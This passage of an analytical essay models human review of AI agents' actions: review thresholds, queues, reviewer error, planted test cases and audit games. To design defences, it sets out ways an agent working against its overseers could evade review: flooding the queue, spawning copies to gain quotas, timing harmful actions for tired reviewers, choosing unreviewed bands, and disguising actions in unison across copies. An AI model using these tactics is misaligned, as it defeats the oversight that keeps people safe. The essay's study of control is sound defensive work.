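Wu and colleagues also tried collecting tasks into batches and assigning each batch as a whole. On bank customer data, batches of 100 gave slightly fewer errors than assigning tasks one by one. Very small batches made it hard to keep to the shares, and very large ones delayed learning, so medium-sized batches had the lowest error. An organisation could collect suspicious actions for an hour and review the 21 most worth reviewing, but each action would then wait half an hour on average before review.

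### Changing the thresholds with the queue

When reviewers are idle, they could check actions in bands 4 and 5 as well as band 3. As the queue grows, the two thresholds should move closer together, as they did when the price of a review went up, until only band 3 goes to review.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study a system whose automatic decisions sometimes become less reliable. They prove that the threshold for sending a case to a person should rise as the backlog grows and fall when the automatic decisions get worse. Both conditions can occur at once, for example when agents start a new kind of work. They also find that above a certain workload, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. Their proofs assume random arrivals and exponential review times, and they did not test the policy on a real system.

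The case for moving thresholds is strong, since even the simple limit of eight cases gave more reviews and shorter waits. But an action's treatment then depends on how busy the reviewers are, so anyone who can lengthen the queue can move the thresholds.

### Reserving places for severe cases

The 50 irreversible actions a day that the organisation always reviews shouldn't wait behind routine ones. With 475 arrivals a day and first-come, first-served reviews, cases wait about 55 minutes on average before review. If the 50 go to the front, the same formulas give them a wait of about three minutes, and the other 425 wait only six minutes longer.

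Giving one group of cases priority can shut out another entirely if the first group is too large. Lykouris and Weng give an example with text posts and video posts, in which 95% of the videos are harmful but the system doesn't yet have the data to show it. Reviewers always work on the longer queue, and the text queue is always longer, so with high probability they never review a video. Lykouris and Weng solve this by adding a priority queue, limited to one post at a time, for types of post on which the system has too little data. Reserving a few places for severe actions would work the same way and take little of the reviewers' time.

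Hospitals have a similar problem when AI sorts scans into suspected positives and negatives. *When AI Is Not Enough (2025)* derives a priority index for the two groups and adds limits on waiting times, so that patients with a negative AI result, some of whom are ill, don't wait too long. Delays in a low-priority review queue carry a similar risk, because some of the actions in it are harmful.

### Letting cases expire

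A review is useless if the action no longer matters by the time the review happens. For example, an agent may be waiting to edit a file that somebody else has since rewritten. The organisation can give each action a time limit, after which the action leaves the queue and the fallback applies. Reviewers then don't spend an overloaded day on outdated cases, as they would in Lykouris and Weng's example where the system admits every post.

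The organisation should decide in advance what happens to actions that nobody reviews before they expire. If they run automatically, any action can get through unreviewed when the queue is long enough. Severe actions should therefore be rejected when they expire, and the agent can propose them again if they are still needed. It may be reasonable to let a routine edit run after an hour if somebody can undo it.

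### Holding an action or reviewing it afterwards

Lykouris and Weng's system acts first and lets a reviewer correct it later. This avoids delay and can be the better choice when harm builds up slowly. Suppose a harmful action causes a loss equal to 10 reviews an hour until somebody reverses it, and holding a harmless one still causes a loss of half a review an hour. In band 3, the average hourly loss is 0.16 if the action runs while it waits and 0.49 if it is held. In band 4, the losses are 2.50 and 0.38. The two are equal when *p* is about 5%, so the system should let actions below that level run while they wait and hold the rest.

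The comparison changes if the damage is immediate and permanent. With *a* at 1,000, letting a band 3 action run causes an immediate loss of 16.39, the same as holding it for 33 hours. A later review could still reveal that the agent was untrustworthy, but it wouldn't undo the harm.

### Surges of suspicious-looking cases

Suppose a software update makes 1,000 harmless actions look like band 3 within an hour. If all of them join the review queue, the backlog takes about 40 days to clear, because the queue already receives 475 cases a day and reviewers can handle only 25 more. With a limit of eight cases in the system, the queue returns to normal within the hour. But the update supplies 96% of that hour's band 3 actions, so on average fewer than one of the hour's 21 reviews goes to an action from any other source.

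An agent working against its overseers could cause such a surge deliberately. If the system allows actions that reviewers don't have time to check, a harmful action can get through without review. If the system rejects them instead, it blocks the harmful action, but also much of other agents' honest work.

A quota for each source limits the damage in both cases. If no source may hold more than two of the eight places, about 16 of the hour's 21 reviews still go to everybody else. The organisation should count sources by the person or account that started the work, because otherwise an agent that can launch copies of itself could get a new quota for each copy. The organisation could also apply the quota only when the queue is nearly full, so that places don't stay empty on quiet days.

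Actions above the quota should stay blocked, and one reviewer can examine the source as a whole instead of reviewing each action separately. If the cause is a software update, this may settle hundreds of cases at once, though a harmful action could be hidden among them. A quota does little against a surge that comes from many sources at once. In that case, an organisation can slow down or pause its own agents until the reviewers catch up, whereas a social network can't ask its users to post less.

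## Allowing for reviewers who miss harmful actions

The calculations so far assume that every review ends in the right decision, but reviewers sometimes release a harmful action or block a harmless one. The *catch rate*, *s*, is the share of reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer blocks, and *f* is the share of reviewed harmless actions that the reviewer blocks.

### What a review costs when reviewers make mistakes

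A review still takes *r* of somebody's time. If the action is harmful, the reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *s*, which costs *a*. If it is harmless, the reviewer blocks it with probability *f*, which costs *b*. The expected cost is therefore:

$$\text{review: } r + p(1-s)\,a + (1-p)\,f\,b$$

With an error-free reviewer, this is just *r*, as before. Comparing it with the costs of accepting and rejecting gives new thresholds:

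$$\text{lower} = \frac{r+fb}{sa+fb} \qquad\quad \text{upper} = \frac{(1-f)\,b-r}{(1-s)\,a+(1-f)\,b}$$

The table uses the same costs as before (*a* is 1,000, *b* is 10 and *r* is 1) and applies to reviewers who never block a harmless action.

| Catch rate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Bands in the review region | Reviews per day |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 100% | 0.10% | 90% | 2 to 5 | 9,995 |
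| 99% | 0.10% | 45% | 2 to 4 | 9,945 |
| 90% | 0.11% | 8.2% | 2 and 3 | 9,825 |
| 75% | 0.13% | 3.5% | 3 | 915 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 1.8% | 3 | 915 |
| 13.6% | 0.74% | 1.03% | none | 0 |

The upper threshold moves much faster than the lower one because a careless review can let through an action that the system would otherwise have rejected. When the system would have accepted the action anyway, a careless review wastes time but adds no harm.

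Review is worth having for some value of *p* only if

$$r < (s-f)\,\frac{ab}{a+b}$$

In the example, *s* must exceed *f* by at least 10.1 percentage points. A reviewer who blocked harmful and harmless actions equally often would be useless even if the reviews were free.

Rejecting a band 3 action costs 9.84 on average. With *f* at zero, reviewing the action costs less only if *s* is above about 46%, or above 40% if the organisation has already paid for the reviewers' time and *r* drops out. Each percentage point of *f* raises both thresholds by 0.6 of a point.

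The more suspicious bands require far better reviewers. Reviewing beats rejecting only if *s* is above 97.4% in band 4 and 99.9% in band 5. The cost rule that assumes error-free reviewers sent both bands to review, and this was its recommendation most sensitive to reviewer error.

The choice of queue also matters more when reviewers miss harmful actions. With 500 reviews a day and a catch rate of 90% in every band, the value-first queue saves about 4,100 a day instead of 4,918. The riskiest-first queue makes the organisation about 3,300 a day worse off than having no reviewers, because its reviewers release about seven harmful actions from bands 4 and 5 that the system would have blocked. This loss depends on rejection being the fallback. If every unreviewed action runs, a reviewer who catches only some of the harmful ones still helps, and reviewers should still check the riskiest actions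 first.

### A test of approval prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) includes a large test of how often people stop a dangerous command. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running code. Users could approve each step through a prompt. The article announced that an automatic check would replace most of these prompts by default, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison.

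A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

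The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this fall could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions. The testers also added little to the automatic check, refusing only six of the 116 commands it let through.

If reviewers caught 13.6% of harmful actions, reviewing an action in band 3 would cost 15.2, compared with 9.8 for rejecting it. If they caught 5%, reviewing would cost 16.6, slightly more than accepting everything in the band.

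These rates aren't good estimates for trusted reviewers. The testers were approving prompts in the middle of other work, and a mistake could not have damaged anything they owned. A dedicated auditor with ten minutes per case would presumably do much better. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and an agent working against its overseers would probably choose something harder to recognise.

People seem to engage more with one substantial proposal than with a stream of small requests. In practice, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so the 97% figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones people missed.

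### Errors by clerks and patent examiners

Dedicated reviewers in record linkage also make mistakes. For the 2021 census of England and Wales, the statistics office had to match census records to a follow-up survey with fewer than 0.1% false matches and fewer than 0.25% missed matches. In *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy*, Shipsey and Edwards (2021) expected software to make most of the matches and clerical reviewers to make most of the mistakes. They describe the reviewers' work as repetitive but demanding great concentration. The work also has no firm rules, because software would already apply any that existed.

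Reviewers can disagree about the same records. In a study of child health records in Laos, *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, three people examined the same 5,740 records. They found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matches, and all three agreed on 3,191. They therefore disagreed on more than 200 records, and at least one of them must have been wrong about each.

Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, found surprisingly little research on how best to conduct clerical review. They judged samples of difficult record pairs themselves, without knowing the answers, and varied both the mix of pairs and the fields shown. The fields mattered more than the mix, and the reviewers seemed to rely on mental pictures of a match. This is a reason to show people reviewing an AI agent's actions the surrounding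 work as well as the command. It also suggests that a harmful action may get through if it doesn't fit any reviewer's picture of sabotage.

Patent offices provide better evidence about time pressure. In the United States, patent examiners get fewer hours for each application after they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions, so the results do not simply reflect differences between strict and lenient examiners. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications and that examiners at a senior grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at a junior one.

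*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on the limits of human review, cites evidence that the average validity of the patents fell as more were granted, which suggests that the additional patents were less sound. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse a patent tends to grant it. A hurried reviewer of an agent's action would be in much the same position if the default were to approve anything without an obvious fault.

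### When harmful cases are rare

In the value-first queue, only about 1.6% of the actions that reviewers see are harmful. Psychology experiments that ask people to find a letter T among many Ls, or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, show that people miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare.

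*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large shift towards demanding more evidence before answering "present" when targets were rare, but no clear change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. Professionals did not differ detectably from novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller than the reported average, because small studies tended to find the largest effects.

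The remedy depends on why reviewers miss harmful actions. If they could no longer recognise such actions, the organisation would need to give them more training or better evidence. If they mostly demand too much proof, it may be able to change their expectations. Feedback affects those expectations. The shift was larger when people learned the right answer after every case, probably because nearly every answer confirmed that there was nothing to find.

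But an uneven mix of cases can also cause the opposite error. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. A deferral system had passed these images on to people. When half the images were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, this fell to 62%. Accuracy on the images that were not smooth also fell when those were the common class.

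Pesenti and colleagues suggest, based on an exploratory analysis, that people expected a more even mix and started to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Their participants received no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people without feedback widened a category as its members became rarer, which might be the same effect.

Reviewing an agent's actions resembles both tasks. Looking for one malicious line in a long program is a search, and reviewers might stop too early, which lowers *s*. Deciding whether an unusual command counts as harmful is a classification, and reviewers who haven't seen a harmful command for days might start to block harmless ones, which raises *f*. Neither literature gives a catch rate for AI actions, so the organisation has to measure its own reviewers' rate.

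### Reviewers who tire or drift

A reviewer's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning, so *f* rose from 17% to 28%. The same change among band 3 reviewers would raise the catch rate they needed from 56% to 63%.

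Standard methods for learning to defer assume that the person's accuracy stays the same. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead makes it depend on how many cases the person has already handled in the session. In one simulated example, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up and then falls towards 70%. Passing a case to the person can therefore lower their accuracy on later ones. The system learns by trial and error which cases are worth passing on, within limits on the person's total workload. It did better than four earlier methods on four collections of images, but all the tired people were simulated.

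Mou and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the decline. Their system adjusts how much it passes on to the person based on whether the person's recent decisions were right. They tested it on everyday images with accuracy curves from three real annotators, and the person and classifier together were 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than with a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though there were too few answers from one annotator to be sure.

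Most of this gain came from learning how accuracy usually declines. Removing all feedback about the person's recent decisions reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, although feedback mattered more when the person didn't follow the usual pattern. An organisation that knows how accuracy usually changes could therefore get much of the benefit from a simple schedule that sends the person fewer cases late in a shift.

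In both systems, the classifier takes over when the person tires. In AI control, this is only safe if the automatic decision is safe. For band 3 the automatic decision is rejection, so tired reviewers would lead to more blocked work. If it were acceptance, an agent could benefit from waiting until late in the shift to attempt a harmful action. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely passes cases to a person cannot detect when that person has recovered. The organisation would need to keep sending every reviewer a few cases.

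### Planting test cases

The catch rate can't be calculated from ordinary records, because nobody knows about the harmful actions that reviewers missed. One way to find them is to check the reviewers' work. In the census project, Shipsey and Edwards planned for experts to recheck around 10% of clerical decisions, and more for new staff. Rechecking works less well when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the reviewers in the example do 500 reviews a day in band 3 with a catch rate of 60%. They release about 495 actions a day, of which about three are harmful. Even an expert who never missed anything would find a harmful one only about every three days by rechecking 50 of the released actions a day.

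Planted cases are much quicker. The organisation inserts actions it knows are harmful into the queue and counts how many the reviewers block. If a reviewer approves a planted action, the system must cancel it, as the vendor did in Anthropic's study. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require a similar system in airports, which projects images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Screeners learn immediately when they have spotted one, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

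If 25 of the 500 daily reviews were planted cases, the organisation would have 100 results after four days. If reviewers blocked 60 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, which is above the 46% that band 3 requires. The planted cases would replace 25 real reviews a day, worth about 82 in total at that catch rate. Measuring each of ten reviewers this precisely would take 40 days.

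Planted cases may also improve the reviewers' work, because reviewers would no longer expect almost every action to be harmless. With 25 planted cases a day, the share of harmful actions in the queue would rise from 1.6% to about 6.6%. Becker and colleagues tested planted targets on students searching for letters. In one experiment, they raised detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The planted targets seemed to help by making targets seem more common, and feedback alone was not enough to explain the benefit.

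The improvement was narrow, however. In another experiment, the students had to look for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were one letter, the students got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but planted targets didn't make them inspect more of the display. Similarly, reviewers who often see planted password thefts might get better at noticing stolen passwords but no better at noticing sabotage.

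The measured catch rate has the same limitation, because it covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. The organisation should therefore vary the planted cases widely and assume that the measured rate is probably too high. Planted cases must also look like real ones, or the organisation will measure how well reviewers spot tests.

Other remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by one group of psychologists, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

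### Fewer reviews, second readers and rotation

The organisation can also change how its reviewers spend their time. When it has already paid for their time and *f* is zero, a review in band 3 saves

$$16.39\,(s-0.4)$$

Review therefore does harm when the catch rate is below 40%, and improvements above that point raise the saving considerably. Suppose that doubling the time per review from ten minutes to 20 would raise *s* from 60% to 90%. Reviewers could then do only 250 reviews a day, but the total saving would rise from about 1,640 to 2,050. If the longer reviews only raised *s* from 80% to 90%, the total would fall from about 3,280 to 2,050, and the organisation should keep the shorter reviews.

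The patent evidence shows how close this choice can be. IPWatchdog reports an estimate by Frakes and Wasserman that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, puts the cost of the extra time at $660 million a year. It also reports estimated savings of more than $490 million from fewer lawsuits and more than $110 million from fewer challenges at the patent office. These savings might not quite cover the cost, though applicants could save money as well.

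A second reader also halves the number of cases that reviewers can cover. If two reviewers worked separately, missed harmful actions independently and could each block an action, a catch rate of 60% would become 84%. In band 3, using two readers per action would save more in total than using one if each reader had a catch rate below about 63%. Above that, it would be better to use one reader per action and cover twice as many actions. Sending only the released actions to a second reader would hardly reduce the work, because about 98% of the actions in band 3 are harmless.

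The assumption that the two readers err independently is doubtful, since a well-disguised action would tend to fool both. A second reader also adds another chance to block harmless work. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection over a second reader.

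Repeated reviews can also help to measure reviewers' errors. *Measuring the Quality of a Probabilistic Linkage through Clerical-Reviews* (Abeysundera, Akpoué and colleagues) describes a Statistics Canada method in which several people independently review the same sample of pairs, and a statistical model estimates their error rates from how often they agree. The arithmetic is the same as for estimating *m* and *u*, with three reviewers in place of three fields. But this again requires independent errors, and band 3 has so few harmful actions that the estimates would be poor without a very large sample.

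Rotating reviewers is the most direct way to deal with fatigue. The census office studied how long clerks should work before taking a break and how long they could work in a day before their accuracy declined. In the running example, each reviewer does 48 reviews in an eight-hour shift. Suppose *s* is 90% for the first 24 and 50% for the rest. Reviewers working full shifts would then save about 2,460 a day. If they all stopped after 24 reviews and went back to engineering work, the same 500 reviews would save about 4,100. The total hours of review would be the same, but the organisation would need 21 trusted reviewers instead of ten or eleven.

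## Spreading reviews against an adversary who knows the rule

Tired or hurried reviewers miss some of the harmful actions they review. An informed adversary, who knows the rule but not the outcome of any random draw, can avoid review altogether by choosing harmful actions that the rule never sends to a reviewer.

Suppose an agent working against its overseers can choose how suspicious its harmful action looks. Less suspicious actions can do less damage, so the agent could do damage of 1,000 in band 3, 800 in band 2 and 100 in band 1. The system rejects everything in bands 4 and 5 and accepts every unreviewed action in the other three. Assume for now that reviewers make no errors.

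If harmful actions stayed in the bands shown in the original table, all 500 reviews should go to band 3, where one action in 61 is harmful, compared with one in 891 in band 2. Reviewers would then check 55% of band 3, and an attempt there would do expected damage of 454. But an informed adversary would use band 2, where nobody reviews actions, and be certain to do damage of 800. Checking 183 actions in band 3 would have been enough to make band 2 the better choice for this adversary, so the other 317 reviews do nothing to stop it.

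Choosing predictably which actions to review within a band has the same weakness. If reviewers always took the first 500 actions of the day, the adversary would wait until after the 500th. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to those a monitor triggers, since agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

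### Committing to a random rule

Game theorists call this kind of problem an *inspection game*. An inspector with limited resources decides whether to inspect, and another party decides whether to break a rule. If the inspector always inspects, the other party complies and the inspections are wasted. If the inspector then stops, the other party again has an incentive to break the rule.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a version in which one AI system answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. The first system gains something from a persuasive but wrong answer and loses reward if an audit exposes it. It does better by behaving well when

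$$\text{audit rate} \times \text{penalty} > \text{gain from misbehaving}$$

Suppose the gain is 1 and the penalty is 4. The auditor earns 10 for each catch and loses 1 for each audit. In the only equilibrium, the auditor checks 25% of answers and the other system misbehaves 10% of the time. If the system misbehaved less often, the auditor would lose more from auditing than it earned, and would stop.

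Doubling the penalty to 8 halves the audit rate to 12.5%, but the system still misbehaves 10% of the time. A heavier penalty makes misbehaviour less attractive, so the auditor can check less often, until misbehaviour is as attractive as before. Agarwal and colleagues warn of this effect.

The result changes if the auditor can commit to a rate in advance. With a penalty of 4, announcing a 26% audit rate and keeping to it would make misbehaviour a losing choice every time. This is *Stackelberg* play, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it and responds. The strategy can be random, so the adversary can know the audit rate without knowing which actions the reviewers will check.

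Keeping to the rate is hard when audits find nothing. Reviewers who checked band 2 at random would find one ordinary harmful action in every 891 reviews, and a manager who saw this would be tempted to move the reviewers to band 3. An organisation could guard against this by having software select the cases and letting nobody skip one.

There isn't always a best rule to commit to. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) models a client who pays for work and commits to inspecting it at random. The model has no Stackelberg equilibrium. Contracts that come close to the best possible result offer an enormous payment with a tiny probability, so no client could afford to honor them and no cautious worker would accept them.

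### Audit games

In *Audit Games* (2013), Blocki, Christin and colleagues apply Stackelberg play to organisations such as hospitals, where employees may look at patient records without good reason. The hospital has a list of targets and can audit one of them. It commits to an audit probability for each target and to a punishment for anyone it catches. The employee then attacks whichever target offers the highest expected payoff:

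$$(1-q)\times\text{gain if not audited} + q\times(\text{gain if audited} - \text{punishment})$$

Here *q* is the target's audit probability. Punishment also costs the hospital something, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

The method solves a separate problem for each target, on the assumption that the employee would choose that target. Each solution gives the audit probabilities and punishment that are best for the hospital while keeping every other target no more attractive than the chosen one. The best of these solutions is the best policy. If the punishment is fixed, each problem is a linear programme. Choosing the punishment as well is harder, because the punishment is multiplied by the audit probability, and a simple search can stop at the wrong level. Blocki and colleagues show how to get as close to the best policy as desired in reasonable computing time.

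In their solution, apart from some special cases, every other target that the hospital audits is exactly as attractive as the chosen one. This is because the hospital could move any effort spent on a less attractive target somewhere more useful.

The hospital doesn't need to keep its audit probabilities secret. Blocki and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a good method should remain secure even if everyone knows how it works. This seems the right standard for AI agents, since an agent may have access to the organisation's code and documents.

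The 2013 game has a single audit to allocate. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, allow several auditors, each of whom can check only certain targets. For example, a manager may audit only direct reports, and a financial specialist may be unable to judge a privacy violation. If only two people can check a set of targets, the audit probabilities in that set can add up to at most two. Blocki and colleagues prove that constraints of this kind are enough, so the hospital can choose probabilities that satisfy them and then work out who audits what.

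The same constraint would apply to reviewers of AI actions. Suppose only two of them understand the payment system, and together they can do 96 reviews a day. If agents propose 400 changes to that system in a day, the two can check at most 24% of them, even if other reviewers are idle. An informed adversary would notice this limit. An organisation with 500 reviews a day may therefore be much weaker in some areas than that total suggests, and training a third payment specialist could help more than hiring another general reviewer.

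### Ordering database alerts

In real audits, the number of cases is also unpredictable. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened electronic patient records about 1.8 million times each workday. These accesses set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers could investigate. An alert might mean that an employee had opened the record of someone with the same surname or home address.

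A complete policy would specify which alerts to check for every possible combination of alert counts, which is far too much to calculate. Yan and colleagues use a simpler policy that caps the effort auditors may spend on each type of alert and has them work through the types in a random order. The caps stop one common type from using up the whole budget, and the random order stops attackers from knowing which type will come last.

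Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard even if the order is fixed, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate search. In a small artificial case where they could calculate the true optimum, the search came within about 1% of it after trying 2.5% of the possible caps.

One test compared policies on 28 workdays of Vanderbilt logs, with simulated attackers who knew the policy. Auditing the most damaging types first, in a fixed order, did very badly because attackers could work around it. Random caps did better, and the optimised policy did best. With a budget of less than a quarter of the average number of alerts, the optimised policy deterred every attacker. A second test on credit card applications gave a similar ranking.

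The study did not test whether audits deter real employees, though. Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties, and assumed that each attacker was rational, made a single instantaneous attack and gained exactly what the hospital lost. The results are good evidence against auditing in a fixed order when attackers know it, but only weak evidence about how many audits a real hospital needs.

### Equalising the gain from misreporting

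Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study many people who may each lie about themselves to get a larger payment, such as applicants for a benefit with a limit on savings. Each person has a true type and reports a type, and higher types receive more money. Anyone who falsely reports type *k* can expect

$$\text{pay}(k) - q_k\,\text{pen}(k)$$

where *q<sub>k</sub>* is the audit rate for that report and pen(*k*) is the penalty for a false one. An honest person simply receives the payment for their true type.

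The value of a lie doesn't depend on who tells it, so everyone who lies has the same best report or set of equally good reports. The best responses therefore follow a threshold: people tell the truth if their honest payment is higher than the value of the best lie, and lie if it is lower.

One of the paper's simulations uses payments of 1, 2 and 3 and a penalty equal to the payment plus 1.5. If the agency audited 20% of claims to the middle type and 40% of those to the top type, a false claim to the middle type would be worth 1.3 and a false claim to the top type 1.2. The lowest type would therefore claim to be the middle type, while the other two would be honest. The agency could reduce its audits of top claims to about 38% without changing anyone's behaviour, because both lies would then be worth 1.3.

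These are *equalised* audit rates. In general, the rate that reduces the value of a lie to *u* is

$$q_k = \frac{\text{pay}(k)-u}{\text{pen}(k)}$$

To make everyone honest in the example, the agency must make both lies worth slightly less than 1, which requires audit rates just above 29% and 44%. If a lie were worth exactly 1, the lowest type would be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and Das and colleagues assume that people then do whatever is worst for the agency. Some of their games therefore have no exact optimum, because the agency can always audit slightly less and stay above the threshold.

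Their less obvious result is that a small audit budget can lead to two equilibria, one where everyone is honest and one where everyone who could gain by lying does. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. Lying is unprofitable if more than 25% of the claims for 2 are audited. If everyone is honest, there are 500 such claims, and 200 audits cover 40% of them, which is enough to deter lying. But if everyone claims 2, the same 200 audits cover only 20% of the claims, so lying remains profitable.

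Das and colleagues prove that mass lying can persist under any policy if the budget is at most

$$\text{number of people}\times\frac{\text{highest payment}-\text{next highest}}{\text{penalty for a false top claim}}$$

In this case that is 250 audits. With a larger budget, the agency can threaten to use all of it on top claims whenever too many arrive, which makes mass lying unstable. It would then need to carry out only a little over 125 audits to keep people honest, though it still needs the remaining capacity to make the threat credible.

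For AI agents, a report corresponds to how an action looks, and a false report to a disguise. Mass misreporting is a realistic danger because many copies of one model would probably respond to a rule in the same way. If they all used the same disguise at once, a fixed number of reviews would cover a smaller share of those actions, just when the organisation needed to review more. The average audit rate from quiet days would overstate the share reviewed at such a time.

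Das and colleagues also show how to learn good audit rates when the mix of types is unknown and changes over time. The average shortfall per round relative to the best fixed rates shrinks towards zero. But the learner has to see how well each round went, so an organisation can't learn from thefts it never discovers.

### Spreading 500 reviews

In the running example, the expected damage from an adversary that scores in a given band is that band's damage multiplied by the share of the band that goes unreviewed. This is Das and colleagues' formula with the penalty equal to the payment, because the adversary loses only the damage the blocked action would have done.

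The best way to spread the reviews is to fill in from the top, which Das and colleagues call water-filling. The organisation reviews band 3, where the damage is highest, until an attempt there is worth no more than one in band 2. This takes 183 reviews. It then divides the other 317 so that the two bands remain equally attractive:

$$1{,}000\,(1-q_3) = 800\,(1-q_2) \qquad\quad 915\,q_3 + 8{,}910\,q_2 = 500$$

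The solution is to review 22.6% of band 3 (about 207 actions a day) and 3.3% of band 2 (about 293). An attempt in either band then does expected damage of 774, compared with 800 if nobody checks band 2. Band 1 gets no reviews because an attempt there does damage of only 100.

This is a small improvement for 317 reviews. Each of the first 183 reviews reduces the expected damage of an attempt by about 1.1, but each later one reduces it by only 0.08 because band 2 is so large. It would take about 8,620 reviews a day to reduce the expected damage to 100, the point at which band 1 would become equally attractive to the adversary.

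Rejecting all of band 3 frees every review for band 2. Reviewers could then check 5.6% of band 2, and the expected damage per attempt would be 755. This also blocks 900 harmless actions, at a cost of 9,000 a day. The protection against the adversary doesn't justify that cost by itself, since it saves only 19 per attempt and there would have to be about 480 attempts a day to break even. But at the costs in the earlier sections, the ordinary harmful actions in band 3 already justify rejecting it.

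Reviewer errors have little effect on these figures. If reviewers caught 90% of the harmful actions they saw, 500 reviews would be as effective as 450 error-free ones, and the lowest achievable expected damage would rise from 774 to 778. A better monitor would have a much larger effect. If a harmful action could do only 600 damage and still land in band 2, the same 500 reviews, reallocated across the bands, would reduce the expected damage to about 592.

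### Repeated attempts

Audits do more against an adversary that has to act many times. Suppose reviewers check 0.5% of all actions at random and catch 90% of the harmful ones they see. The chance of catching any one attempt is 0.45%. After *n* attempts, the chance of at least one detection is

$$1-(1-0.0045)^n$$

It reaches 50% after 154 attempts and 95% after 665. Making 665 attempts takes about a week at 100 a day and nearly two years at one a day.

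*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to audits of companies' data protection. Each year an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in them, so the chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three.

The formula assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching the adversary. That is reasonable for the random selection of actions but doubtful for the reviewer's ability to recognise harm. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions because they recognise nine kinds of harm out of ten, an adversary that uses the tenth kind will never be caught, whether it acts once or 10,000 times. Reviewers with different training and varied planted cases would help close such gaps.

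A random audit of this kind gives almost no protection against a single grave action. An agent that needs to delete the backups only once would succeed 99.55% of the time. The organisation needs to guarantee review of such actions, as in the earlier sections, where reviews were reserved for 50 irreversible actions a day.

Review rates that equalise the damage from one attempt can also protect poorly against many attempts. They leave band 1 unreviewed, so an adversary could carry out eight actions there, each with damage of 100, to do as much harm as with one action in band 2, and could then continue indefinitely.

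To limit this, the organisation can set audit rates so that an adversary expects to do the same total damage in every band before it is first caught and shut down. If reviewers make no errors, that total is the damage per attempt multiplied by (1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the band's audit rate. The best audit rates are then roughly proportional to the damage possible in each band. The table compares four ways to use the 500 reviews.

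| Use of reviews | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Expected damage from one attempt | Expected total before first detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All in band 3 | 0% | 0% | 54.6% | 800 | No limit |
| Equal damage per attempt | 0% | 3.3% | 22.6% | 774 | No limit |
| Same rate everywhere | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 995 | 199,000 |
| Equal total damage | 0.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 971 | 33,650 |

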